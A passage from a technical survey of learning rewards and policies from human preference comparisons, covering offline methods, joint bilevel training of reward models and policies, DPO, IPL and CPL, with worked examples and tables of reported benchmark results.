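which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1 and 4.6 for ε = 0.01. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers limited the loss from a wrong label but still rewarded ever larger gaps. The smoothing has a cost, because it also shrinks correct gaps. With ε = 0.1, a true gap of 1 becomes about 0.78 even with unlimited labels. Bai and colleagues found that tasks with few labels did best with a larger ε and tasks with many labels with a smaller one.

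In stage two, STAR trains an extra critic whose targets use only recorded actions. It then penalises the policy for moving away from the actions this critic scores highly. On a simulated running task, STAR's value estimates were 7% too high, compared with 25% and 32% for two earlier methods. Removing either label smoothing or the policy penalty lowered performance on all three tasks tested. On opening a window, the success rate was 65% with both, 50% without label smoothing, 41% without the policy penalty and 10% with neither.

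Bai and colleagues also compared offline methods on existing human labels. The plain method and the one with the true reward used the same policy algorithm:

| Tasks (four in each group) | True reward | Plain two-stage | Inverse Preference Learning | DTR | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 16.7 | 55.9 | 58.7 |
| Locomotion | 84.4 | 62.4 | 79.1 | 88.7 | 91.5 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 | 74.3 | 77.0 |

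In the mazes, DTR and STAR recovered nearly all of the performance that the plain method lost by using a learned reward. STAR's lead over DTR is much less certain. It was about 5% in the mazes, where standard deviations on individual mazes were 10 to 17 points, and 3% in locomotion. Both figures are far below the 29.7% offline improvement in the paper's abstract. The locomotion scores also come from D4RL, where a policy can often do well with a poor reward. On the robot-arm tasks, Hejna and Sadigh's older method did best.

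### Good behaviour that the data never contained

A cautious policy avoids untested good actions as well as untested bad ones. In the example, one of the two rare responses is worth 1, twice as much as the safe response, but the chi-squared policy earns about 0.49 because it hardly ever gives that rare response. Huang and colleagues point out that no method could reliably do better with those labels, because the labels don't distinguish the best response from the worthless one.

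The same applies to a drawer whose catch releases only after a push. If no recorded attempt includes a push, the least favourable plausible reward gives pushing a low score, and a support constraint rules it out. The coverage coefficient for the successful policy is infinite, so the guarantees do not bound the regret against it. They ensure only that the learned policy is about as good as the best one the recordings cover, which may pull on the handle without ever opening the drawer.

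Increasing β or widening the set of plausible rewards makes this worse, while reducing either exposes the policy to reward errors again. Adding labels to the recorded attempts doesn't help either. Someone has to record the arm pushing the drawer, or let it try, and then compare the push with a tug.

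## Updating the reward model and the policy together

In plain alternation, the arm tries new movements and people compare them, but each model's update treats the other model as fixed. The reward model trains on the labelled behaviour. The policy then trains on the new scores and behaves differently, so the reward model may no longer be accurate for the policy's new behaviour.

Suppose again that medium-length answers are best and the reward model can only score an answer by multiplying its length by a single weight. The sign of the weight depends on which answers people compare, so repeatedly refitting the reward model can make the policy alternate between long and short answers forever.

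*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a reward model that is never refitted may not lead to the best policy, even with unlimited labels on the first policy's responses.

### The two-level problem and its gradient

Several methods treat the policy as a function of the reward. Let w stand for the reward model's parameters, and let π_w be the policy that is optimal for the resulting scores. If A and B are two attempts by that policy and ℓ_w(A, B) is the cross-entropy loss averaged over the person's possible answers, the two-level (or bilevel) problem is

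$$\min_w F(w)=\mathbb E_{A,B\sim\pi_w}\big[\ell_w(A,B)\big],\qquad \pi_w=\arg\max_\pi \hat J_w(\pi).$$

The outer level chooses the reward and the inner level trains the policy. Changing w has two effects on F, so the gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla F(w)=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_w\ell_w(A,B)\big]+\mathbb E\big[\ell_w(A,B)\,\nabla_w\ln p_w(A,B)\big].$$

The first term improves predictions for pairs that the current policy produces. Plain alternation follows only this term, if the labeled pairs come from the current policy. In the second term, p_w(A, B) is the probability that the policy produces the pair (A, B). A change in w that makes poorly predicted pairs rarer lowers F, even if no prediction improves.

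The second term is hard to compute because it requires knowing how the best policy changes when the reward changes slightly. The general method uses the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one entry for every pair of policy parameters. For a policy with 2.6 million parameters, the Hessian has about 7 trillion entries.

There is a shortcut if the inner level adds a bonus for random behaviour, with weight τ. The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's value, and

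$$\nabla_w\ln\pi_w(a\mid s)=\frac1\tau\big[\nabla_wQ_w(s,a)-\nabla_wV_w(s)\big].$$

V_w(s) is the value of the state, including the bonus. Suppose the gripper, when holding the handle, pulls half the time. Raising the score for pulling by 0.1 raises the value of pulling by 0.1 and the value of the state by about 0.05, if nothing later changes. With τ = 0.5, the log-probability of pulling rises by about 0.1. Adding up these changes over every step of both attempts gives the change in ln p_w.

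### Better predictions from a worse policy

The outer loss measures how well the reward model predicts answers, not how well the policy performs. Suppose there are two responses, worth 2 and 0, and the reference policy produces each one half the time. The reward model has one parameter, the gap between their scores, and β is 1. People prefer the better response 88% of the time.

With enough labels, plain alternation finds the correct gap of 2, and the policy gives the better response 88% of the time. At this point the first term of the gradient is zero, but the second is not. The loss is 0.69 when both responses in a pair are the same, because the label is then random, and only 0.37 when they differ. Shrinking the gap makes the policy more varied, so more pairs contain both responses and the average loss falls.

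Solving the two-level problem gives a gap of about 1.1. The average loss drops from 0.62 to 0.59, but the policy now gives the better response only 75% of the time, and its true reward falls from 1.76 to 1.50. Subtracting the part of the loss that comes from randomness in people's choices would make the correct gap a solution again, but nobody knows its size in practice.

So the full gradient can hurt when the reward model can represent the true reward, but it helps when no reward fits everywhere. Small enough steps along this gradient always lower F, which rules out endless swings like those between long and short answers.

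### Shortcuts through the critic and the predicted return

In 2022, Liu, Bai and colleagues, in *Meta-Reward-Net*, linked the two levels through the critic. Their method judges a reward by whether a critic trained on it can predict people's answers. In place of a segment's total score, the prediction uses the critic's value for the segment's first state and action. Each update runs as follows:

1. It copies the critic and trains the copy for one step on the current rewards.
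2. It measures the copy's cross-entropy loss on the labelled pairs.
3. It works out how that loss would have changed if each reward had been slightly different, and adjusts the reward model accordingly.
4. It trains the real critic on the new rewards, then the policy.

If a higher score for touching the handle would have improved the copy's predictions, the update to the reward model raises that score. The method approximates the critic's full response with one training step, so it doesn't need a Hessian. It also keeps the labelled pairs fixed, which avoids the bias towards easily predicted pairs but doesn't account for changes in the policy's behaviour.

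The critic gives only a rough comparison of segments. If two segments start with the same grip and the same command, but one opens the drawer and the other lets go, the critic gives them equal values and predicts that each is equally likely to be preferred. Liu and colleagues therefore keep the ordinary reward loss as well. On simulated robot-arm and locomotion tasks, Meta-Reward-Net outperformed PEBBLE and SURF with few labels, and its critic was more accurate than PEBBLE's.

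Chakraborty, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *REBEL*, start from the two-level problem itself. They let the policy vary freely but penalise it for earning less predicted return than the best policy for the current reward. Differentiating that best return is easy: π_w is already at a maximum, so small changes to it barely matter, and only the direct effect of w on the scores remains. After one more simplification, the reward model minimises

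$$\mathbb E\big[\ell_w(A,B)\big]+\lambda\,\hat J_w(\pi_w),$$

where λ sets the weight of the second term and the current policy stands in for π_w. This lowers the scores of whatever the policy now does, unless the labels support them. It would counteract overrating, much as pessimism does. However, the paper's explanation of the term is the reverse, that it favours rewards under which the current policy earns more. That version would reinforce overrating.

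Part of the penalty may also have no useful effect, because lowering every score equally reduces the penalty without changing any predicted answer. In tests on simulated walker and cheetah robots, with scripted labels and three runs per method, REBEL earned more true reward than PEBBLE or SURF.

### One level for language models

For language models, the KL formula gives the best policy for any reward. Conversely, a policy π is best for the reward β ln(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) substitutes this expression into the outer loss. This leaves the policy's parameters as the only unknowns, so the two-level problem becomes a single-level one.

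The gradient still has two terms. The first is the gradient DPO uses, and the second changes how often the policy produces each pair. Ding and colleagues argue that the second term favours responses that differ as much as possible, which helps exploration. In the two-response example, the second term lowers the better response's share from 88% to 75%.

The experiments gave the extra gradients a weight of only 0.2 or 0.3 and kept most of the original data. Two of the three versions tested replace some human labels with the policy's own judgements, which come from its implied reward. GPT-4 judged the results against the preferred responses in the dataset.

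| Version | New responses | Source of new labels | Win-rate gain over DPO, 0.5 billion parameters | Win rate, 8 billion parameters | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | None | – | 39.1% | – |
| SAIL-DDP | No | Policy | 3.9% | 36.4% | 12% |
| SAIL-DPP | Yes | Policy | 11.6% | 50.4% | 86% |
| SAIL-DPR | Yes | Separate reward model | 11.4% | 47.2% | 189% |

The two versions with large gains both trained on new responses. Ding and colleagues did not compare them with DPO repeated on new responses, so the gains may come entirely from the new responses rather than the extra gradient. In SAIL-DPP, training could become unstable when new data made up more than 30% of the mix or the extra gradient's weight exceeded 0.4.

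### The hypergradient method of July 2026

A robot's policy acts over many steps, so computing the second term requires the value gradients in the formula with τ. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, estimate them the way a critic estimates values. The target at each step is the gradient of the reward there plus γ times the estimate at the next step. Their method, AHO, alternates several policy updates with one reward update that uses both terms. (The paper's printed gradient drops a minus sign, and following it literally would make the predictions worse.)

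To bring the average squared size of ∇F down to ε, AHO needs about 1/ε² samples from the environment, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the best earlier method needed about 1/ε³. In the theory, every reward update uses newly labelled pairs, so the number of labels also grows as 1/ε². The limited capacity of the policy and critic networks adds error beyond ε that more data doesn't reduce.

A small gradient means only that slight changes to the reward no longer improve F. In the two-response example, the gradient is zero at the gap of 1.1, where the policy is worse than under plain alternation.

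The theorem also assumes that the policy's training gradient is small only when the policy is nearly optimal for the current reward, a version of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. This rules out long stalls, such as the one on a mediocre response in Shang and colleagues' tests. The theorem further assumes that the best policy changes smoothly with the reward. Saxena and colleagues remove an earlier requirement that the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition also hold for an objective combining both levels.

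The experiments compared AHO with the earlier 1/ε³ method on a simulated walker and a simulated cheetah, with 500 scripted labels, 500,000 environment steps and five runs per task. AHO earned more reward on both tasks, but the experiments did not include plain alternation. They also set τ to 100, which divides the second term by 100. The results therefore don't show whether accounting for the policy's response helped.

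### Demonstrations as a check on the policy

If all the comparisons come from a fixed dataset, the outer loss no longer depends on the policy, and the two-level problem splits back into the ordinary two stages. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, reconnect the levels by adding demonstrations. The reward must predict the comparisons, and the best policy for that reward must also be likely to produce the demonstrated behaviour. Apart from a constant factor, the demonstrations change the reward parameters in the direction

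$$\mathbb E_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\nabla_w\hat R_w\big]-\mathbb E_{\pi_w}\big[\nabla_w\hat R_w\big].$$

This raises the scores of what the demonstrators do and lowers the scores of what the policy does, until the two effects balance. If the policy gives the overrated, worthless response from the earlier example and the demonstrators never do, its score falls, even if it appears in no comparison. But the score of a good response that no demonstrator had thought of would fall for the same reason.

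Li and colleagues tested whether the final reward model was accurate on the final policy's output. They trained a language model to write positive film reviews, using 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 comparisons. With joint training, the reward model's scores for the policy's reviews had nearly the same distribution as the true scores, but the distributions matched poorly with the ordinary two-stage training.

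On three simulated robots, with 10,000 demonstrations and 20,000 preferences, the joint method also outperformed both the two-stage method and Inverse Preference Learning. The demonstrations were better than the preferred segments in the comparisons. For the hopper, they earned 3,560 on average, against 3,025 for preferred segments and 2,345 for rejected ones. The other methods used the demonstrations only to initialise their policies, so the result reflects the value of using good demonstrations to learn the reward as much as that of joint training.

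### Errors that joint training can fix in place

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) objects that joint training creates its own distribution shift. The reward model shapes the policy, which then produces the data used to update the reward model. Behaviour that the reward model overrates becomes more common in that data, while behaviour it underrates disappears. These errors become hard to correct through feedback once the policy stops producing varied alternatives.

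The danger is greatest for underrated behaviour. Suppose a good response starts with a probability of 5%, and the reward model scores it 1 below the other responses when it should score them all equally. With β at 0.25, training cuts its probability to about 0.1%. In a batch of 100 comparisons, which contains 200 responses, it would have appeared about ten times before training, but afterwards it appears about once in every five batches. An overrated response, by contrast, soon appears in many comparisons, so people can correct its score.

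That correction requires people to keep labeling. R2M, published by Huang and colleagues in January 2026 (not the group behind the chi-squared penalty), updates the reward model without new human labels. A small attention module feeds the reward model the policy's last-layer hidden states, the internal values the policy uses to predict the next token. The influence of these states grows during training. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, labels the highest-scoring one as the winner and trains the reward model on the pair.

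Like the pseudo-labels described earlier, these labels can reinforce the reward model's errors. Huang and colleagues also found that responses to the same prompt became more alike late in training, as expected from Casper and colleagues' objection, and that the reward model gave them nearly identical scores. They added an entropy term to make the scores within each group more distinct. This can sharpen preferences among the responses in a group, but it can't restore responses that the policy no longer produces.

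R2M still worked better than a frozen reward model. In GPT-4-based tests, an 8-billion-parameter chatbot trained with R2M had a length-adjusted win rate of 34.5%, compared with 28.4% with the frozen model. Replacing the hidden states with noise lowered the win rate to 25.4%, so the hidden states carried useful information. The reward model's accuracy on a standard preference dataset rose from 72.3% to 78.6%, although the policy did not generate those test pairs.

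The reward model's own labels were less reliable without the hidden states. Huang and colleagues also tried updating only the model's final layer on these labels. This raised the chatbot's win rate to 31.0%, but lowered the win rate on a summarising task from 75.3% to 66.9%. R2M reached 81.6% on the same task.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts a reward model trained on older comparisons to the current policy's responses, which made the true reward rise faster during training. Together with R2M and the film-review test, this result supports the reply that a reward model can keep up with a changing policy, at least over the course of these experiments. None of them tested whether the policy could recover a good response it had almost stopped producing. The best remedy for that problem is still to keep the policy's responses varied and have people compare them.

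### Labels and computation

Plain alternation needs new comparisons in each round, but the reward update itself is ordinary classification. The joint methods add different costs:

| Method | Human data | Added computation | Tested against plain alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Reward-Net | Same kind of labels | Trial critic update for each reward update | Yes, against PEBBLE |
| REBEL | Same kind of labels | Estimate of the current policy's return | Yes, against PEBBLE |
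| SAIL | No new labels after the first dataset | 12% to 189% more time than DPO | No |
| AHO | Same kind of labels | Estimates of two value gradients | No |
| Joint learning with demonstrations | Fixed comparisons plus demonstrations | Policy samples for each reward update | No, only against a single pass |
| R2M | No new labels | Small attention module and final layer | No, only against updates on the model's own labels |

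Li and colleagues acknowledge that joint training can take significantly more computation. R2M keeps its computation low by freezing the language model inside its reward model, and SAIL-DDP does so by generating no new responses.

In robot control, buying more labels may be cheaper than updating the reward model and the policy together. A person can compare 500 pairs of short clips in under an hour, while Saxena and colleagues' five runs of one algorithm took about seven hours on a single graphics card. Meta-Reward-Net's advantage over PEBBLE was clearest when labels were scarce, which suggests that extra labels can replace some of the benefit of the joint update. The extra computation is easier to justify for long chatbot responses, because each comparison takes a person much longer.

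## Learning the policy from preferences without a separate reward model

Joint training keeps the reward model and adjusts it as the policy changes. Several other methods drop the reward model and fit the policy or its value function directly to the comparisons. They still need an assumption about how preferences depend on the quality of behaviour, so a reward remains implicit in the policy or the value function.

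### Direct preference optimization

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization, or DPO, for language models in 2023. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, set out its logic, which starts from the KL formula for the best policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

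$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x).$$

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a language model. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. With the policy being trained in place of π*, the loss for a pair in which someone preferred y⁺ to y⁻ is

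$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

Training lowers this loss on recorded pairs, much as stage one does for a reward model. It doesn't generate new responses or use reinforcement learning.

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, β is 0.5, and people prefer the better one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. A policy that gives the better response four times as often as the other has an implied reward gap of 0.5 × ln 4, or 0.69, which corresponds to a preference rate of 67%. The loss is lowest when the better response is e², or about 7.4, times as common as the other, which is also the ratio the KL formula gives for a reward gap of 1.

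The loss depends only on the probabilities of responses that appear in comparisons. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B about half the time each and C 0.1% of the time, and people compare only A with B. A policy that gives A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10% has the same loss as one that gives A 2%, B 1% and C 97%, because A is twice as common as B in both. A two-stage method can also overrate C. But if the reward model's scores must lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.5, no response can become more than 7.4 times as common under the KL formula as it is under the reference policy, so C stays below 0.8%.

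This is one reason DPO needs broader coverage than methods that sample from the policy. According to Shi and colleagues, Shusheng Xu and colleagues found in 2024 that DPO can favour responses unlike those in its data. Theorists have proved that versions of DPO that collect fresh comparisons can work under milder coverage conditions. The chi-squared penalty in χPO addresses the same weakness without fresh data.

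### Rewards implied by a value function

A robot's policy acts over many steps, and DPO's shortcut doesn't carry over directly. Inverse Preference Learning, or IPL, removes the reward model by using the critic instead. For a fixed policy, the critic's values determine the reward at every step:

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V(s')\big].$$

Q and V are the critic's values for the action and for the next state. APPO used this relation alongside a fitted reward model, but Hejna and Sadigh use it without one. They add up the implied rewards over each segment, put the totals into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the critic on the preference labels.

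IPL alternates between fitting Q to the comparisons and updating V towards the value of the best policy. The V update is needed because values computed for a bad policy could also imply the right preferences. This update can use unlabelled recordings as well. Once Q and V have settled, the policy learns to favour recorded actions with high values.

Without a separate reward model, the arbitrary constant in the rewards can also keep training from settling. Adding 0.1 to every reward leaves every prediction unchanged but raises every value by 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.99, so training can keep pushing the values upwards. Hejna and Sadigh prevent this by penalizing the average squared implied reward. Removing the penalty lowered the score from 74 to 10 on a hopping task and from 60 to 5 on a walking task. But the penalty sets the constant only by convention, and that choice can be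 wrong for tasks such as the van delivery.

If an episode has only one step, there is no next state, and IPL with a KL penalty becomes DPO.

### Summed reward or lost opportunity

Both methods above assume that people compare the rewards earned within each segment. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) instead assumes that people judge how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. This is the regret formula that worked in the delivery-van study.

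The shortfall is a sum over steps of the optimal advantage, with the sign reversed. An action's advantage is its value minus the value of the state,

$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s),$$

so without a KL penalty the best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse one has a negative advantage. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) avoids estimating the best behaviour for every candidate reward by using the KL formula for many-step tasks, which Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, write as

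$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\ln\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)},$$

where α plays the part of β. The policy's log-probabilities can therefore stand in for the advantages, and the predicted preference is

$$\hat P(A\succ B)=\sigma\!\left(\sum_{t\in A}\gamma^t\alpha\ln\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}-\sum_{t\in B}\gamma^t\alpha\ln\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\right).$$

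Suppose the policy has doubled the probability of both actions in a two-step segment A. In segment B, it has halved the probability of one action and left the other unchanged. Ignoring the discount, the log-ratios add up to 1.39 for A and −0.69 for B. Multiplying the difference by α = 0.5 gives 1.04, which corresponds to a predicted 74% chance that a person prefers A. This calculation needs no critic or model of the environment, so training is entirely supervised learning.

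The assumption about people is what makes this possible. In a task with predictable movements and no discount, the reward earned in a segment is

$$R(\text{segment})=\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{\text{start}})-V^*(s_{\text{end}}).$$

If people compared summed rewards, the two unknown V* terms would remain in the formula unless both segments started in the same state and ran to the end of the task. Two complete responses to one prompt meet both conditions, so CPL's loss is the same as DPO's for language models. The dispute about what people compare when they judge segments therefore doesn't affect language models, but it does affect work with robot clips, which usually start and end in different states.

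*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with two walks towards a goal. Each lasts two steps, with a reward of −1 per step, so both earn −2. The walk that heads straight for the goal has a shortfall of 0, while the one that wastes its moves has a shortfall of 4. The summed-reward formula predicts that people choose between them at random, though most would presumably pick the direct walk.

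The shortfall model also fitted the human answers in the van study better, but it assumes that people know how well the task could go from each state. Someone who doesn't realise that a drawer's catch needs a push may see the push as a mistake. Knox and colleagues accept that their model doesn't describe all human preferences.

### Using an advantage as though it were a reward

If people do judge behavior by how far it falls short of optimal, most reward models have been learning an estimate of the optimal advantage rather than the reward, because fitting the usual formula to their preferences produces that estimate. The second stage, policy learning, then treats the estimate as a reward. Knox and colleagues explained why this often works.

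With a perfect estimate of the advantage, the best action in every state scores 0, so an agent collects the highest possible total, also 0, by always taking the best action. The best policies are therefore the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount factor. Learning also becomes easier because each score already accounts for the action's long-term consequences. In tests on 100 small grid tasks, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from estimated advantages than from the true reward.

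But the second stage is then unnecessary. An agent could simply take the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state.

Running reinforcement learning with estimated advantages as rewards can cause harm when the estimates contain errors. Suppose the best moves in four squares of a grid form a loop, and each has an estimated advantage of 0.1 instead of the correct 0. Each lap adds 0.4 to the total reward, so an agent that doesn't discount the future will circle forever. If each estimate is −0.1 instead, every extra move lowers the total, and the agent may hurry to end the episode, even with a bad outcome. An agent that picks the action with the highest advantage in each state isn't affected, because adding 0.1 to the advantage of every action in a state doesn't change which is highest.

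Knox and colleagues compared the two uses of the estimates in 1,080 runs, with scripted labels that followed the shortfall model. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of them the sign of the best loop's total predicted which approach did better. Adding comparisons with empty steps after the end of an episode, as in the second round of the van study, reduced the problem by bringing the highest score in each state closer to 0. The researchers warn that even with those comparisons, the learned scores often introduce an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the episode.

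They also reinterpret the score used in chatbot training as an advantage instead of a reward. Developers usually treat each reply as a complete task and ignore later turns, which is hard to justify if the score is a reward. If it is an advantage, it already includes the reply's effect on the rest of the conversation, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. The training code is the same under both interpretations.

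### Control experiments

DPPO, by An and colleagues, does not use a Bradley-Terry reward. It measures the average distance between the actions the policy would take and the actions in a segment, then trains the policy to be closer to preferred segments than to rejected ones. Moving away from both segments by the same amount would leave the difference between the two distances unchanged, so DPPO gives the distance to the rejected segment slightly less weight. Moving away from both then increases the loss.

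DPPO still uses a separate model, but it predicts preferences instead of rewards. This model is a classifier that takes two whole segments and predicts which one a person would prefer. It then labels pairs from the unlabelled recordings, so DPPO can use far more data than the human comparisons alone. The classifier also learns to treat heavily overlapping segments as equally good, since a person could hardly tell them apart.

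An and colleagues compared DPPO with Preference Transformer, a two-stage method with a large reward model, and paired that reward model with two offline algorithms. Hejna and Sadigh compared IPL with a plain two-stage method that they had tuned carefully, also on human labels. The table shows average scores, using the better of the two algorithms wherever An and colleagues tried both:

| Method and tasks | True reward | Two-stage | Without a reward model |
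|---|---|---|---|
| IPL, four locomotion and four robot-arm datasets | 81.5 | 83.7 | 79.2 |
| DPPO, six locomotion datasets | 85.1 | 67.8 | 78.8 |
| DPPO, two kitchen datasets | 54.7 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| DPPO, two pen-turning datasets | 52.6 | 48.0 | 75.7 |

Removing the reward model made IPL's results more consistent but did not raise its average score. The standard deviation between runs averaged 4.8 points, compared with 8.2 for the two-stage method. IPL also matched Preference Transformer's average score with less than a tenth as many parameters. However, training was less stable on some datasets because the implied reward and the policy both kept changing.

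Tuning the baseline mattered more than removing the reward model. An earlier implementation of the same plain two-stage method averaged 67.6 on these eight datasets, 16 points below Hejna and Sadigh's version. DPPO's lead is similarly uncertain. On the four hopper and walker datasets that both studies used, Preference Transformer averaged 70 in An and colleagues' runs but 84 in the results its developers had published. DPPO averaged 85, so its lead is 15 points or 1, depending on which baseline figures are right.

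The pen results look the most impressive, since DPPO beat even training on the true reward. DPPO more likely did well by staying close to good recordings than by learning the task from the human labels, because Yang and colleagues, in their work on reward-free representations, found that 60% of those labels for one pen dataset and 55% for the other contradicted the true reward. An and colleagues themselves suspect that the other methods struggled to learn values for a hand with 24 separate controls.

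DPPO did much worse when the recordings came from undirected exploration. In Yang and colleagues' tests with 2,000 scripted labels, it averaged 309 on four quadruped tasks, while a two-stage method averaged 631. On four maze tasks, DPPO averaged 16 and the two-stage method averaged 338. When both segments in a pair are poor, a policy that can only move towards the better one may never do the task well.

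The evidence for CPL in these sources comes from driving tasks for which Gong and colleagues collected human labels. Human judges rated 77% of the CPL policies' behaviour as safe, compared with 63% for a two-stage method that learned separate reward and safety-cost models, and CPL completed the tasks slightly better. Gong and colleagues' own method, PreSa, combines CPL with a safe-or-unsafe label for each segment and was rated 85% safe. The test used only ten trajectories per run, and CPL learned from a different kind of label, an overall preference covering both progress and safety.

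With scripted labels, the comparison was less favourable to PreSa. On four tasks with simulated balls and drones, the two-stage method earned an average reward of 0.53 and PreSa earned 0.28. However, the two-stage method's average cost was 1.71, above the safety limit of 1, while PreSa's was 0.29.

### When one of the models is too simple

DPO and the two-stage method reach the same result when labels are unlimited and cover every response, and the models can represent the true reward and the best policy. Shi and colleagues examined cases where the reward model, the policy model, or both cannot do so. They measured performance by true reward minus the KL penalty.

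The earlier example with short, medium and long answers shows the main cases. Medium answers are worth 1 and the others 0, and the reference policy writes short and medium answers 45% of the time each and long ones 10%. A limited reward model can only multiply length by a weight. A limited policy can only make longer answers more or less common through a single weight on length. With β = 0.1 and unlimited labels, the true rewards come out as follows:

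| Reward model | Policy | Two-stage | DPO on fixed data | DPO with labels on its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | Flexible | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Flexible | Limited | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Limited | Flexible | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Limited | Limited | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.51 |

The limited policy can write medium answers at most 51% of the time. With an accurate reward model, the two-stage method finds the policy that reaches 51%, because stage two evaluates the reward of each available policy. DPO instead chooses the weight that best predicts the labels. Most labels compare short answers with medium ones, so the chosen weight favors longer answers, and the policy writes long answers 88% of the time. Its true reward falls well below its starting value of 0.45.

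When only the reward model is limited, the two-stage method makes the same mistake, but DPO avoids it. When the reward model and the policy are limited in the same way, the two methods produce identical policies. Fresh comparisons of the policy's own answers help because, once the policy often gives long answers, people start choosing medium ones over them.

Shi and colleagues prove the general versions. With an accurate reward model, exact two-stage training always finds the best policy available, while DPO can do worse. Fresh labels don't always close that gap as they do here. With a flexible policy and a poor reward model, DPO has the advantage. If both models are inadequate but one is more flexible than the other, either method can do better.

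Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is usually more limited than the reward model because the policy has a harder function to represent, even though reward models are rarely larger than the policies they train. The chatbot precursor InstructGPT, for instance, had a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a policy with 175 billion.

Their argument is based on language models writing one token at a time. Suppose an opening word carries no reward itself. After opening X, the reference policy produces a good ending worth 1 half the time, and after opening Y it never does. With β = 1, the best policy should multiply the odds of X over Y by (e + 1)/2, about 1.9. A reward model only has to identify good endings, while the policy also has to learn, at the first word, how likely each opening is to lead to one.

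### Whether one stage needs fewer labels

This extra work can also cost labels, even if both models could represent the right answer. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. The best policy's preference for that token also depends on what tends to follow it, which can involve all d features. With n comparisons, a reward model that looks for a simple explanation can reduce its error to about

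$$\sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{n}},$$

whereas the error in DPO's implied reward is at least of order d/n. With 10,000 features, of which 10 matter, k log d is about 92. Ignoring constants, the reward model starts to give useful predictions after roughly a hundred comparisons, and DPO after roughly ten thousand.

This estimator's advantage doesn't hold at every sample size. Its error falls as 1/√n and the lower limit on DPO's error falls as 1/n, so in this example the formulas no longer separate the two methods beyond about a million comparisons. A slower estimator, which searches directly for the best small set of features, reduces the error to k log d/n and keeps its advantage. Both estimators' advantages depend on the reward being simple and on the fitting method exploiting that simplicity, which ordinary reward-model training doesn't do explicitly. The theorem also assumes that the part of the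 model for the second token is fixed at its correct value.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Gokul Swamy and colleagues proposed a more general explanation for this result. If good behaviour is easier to recognise than to produce, fitting a simple reward first narrows the search to policies that are best for some simple reward. For example, whether a drawer is open is easy to judge from one image, whereas the motor commands that open it depend on the whole approach. Their experiments supported this explanation, according to Shi and colleagues. The reward model adds no information, because it is fitted to the same comparisons DPO could use. They also proved that the two methods give equally good policies when their models are equally expressive.

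Shi and colleagues ran their tests on a language model with 774 million parameters, using 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of which responses were better or safer. The fewer the labels, the more a separate reward model outperformed DPO's implied reward on both kinds of preference. In an older analysis by Andi Nika and colleagues, either method can have the smaller bound on statistical error, depending on the number of comparisons. The bound shrinks as √(d/n) for the two-stage method and as d/(βn) for DPO, where n is the number of comparisons and d is the number of features. DPO's bound is smaller once n exceeds d/β², which is 100 comparisons per feature when β = 0.1.

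In robot control, Hejna and Sadigh varied the number of scripted labels on five simulated arm tasks. Neither method had any additional unlabelled recordings. The average scores were:

| Labels | Two-stage | IPL |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 44 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 49 |
| 2,000 | 46 | 55 |
| 4,000 | 60 | 63 |

IPL was slightly behind with 500 labels, where it should have had its largest lead if removing the reward model saved labels. More than two thirds of its lead with 2,000 labels comes from one plate-sliding task, on which the two-stage method scored 24, down from 57 with 1,000 labels. These results show that IPL can drop the reward model with no clear loss in performance, but not that it needs fewer comparisons. Its practical benefit is that it needs less tuning. In the tests, training a reward model for too few or too many steps led to worse policies, and finding the right number usually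 takes an extra set of labels for validation.

### Learning the environment before any labels

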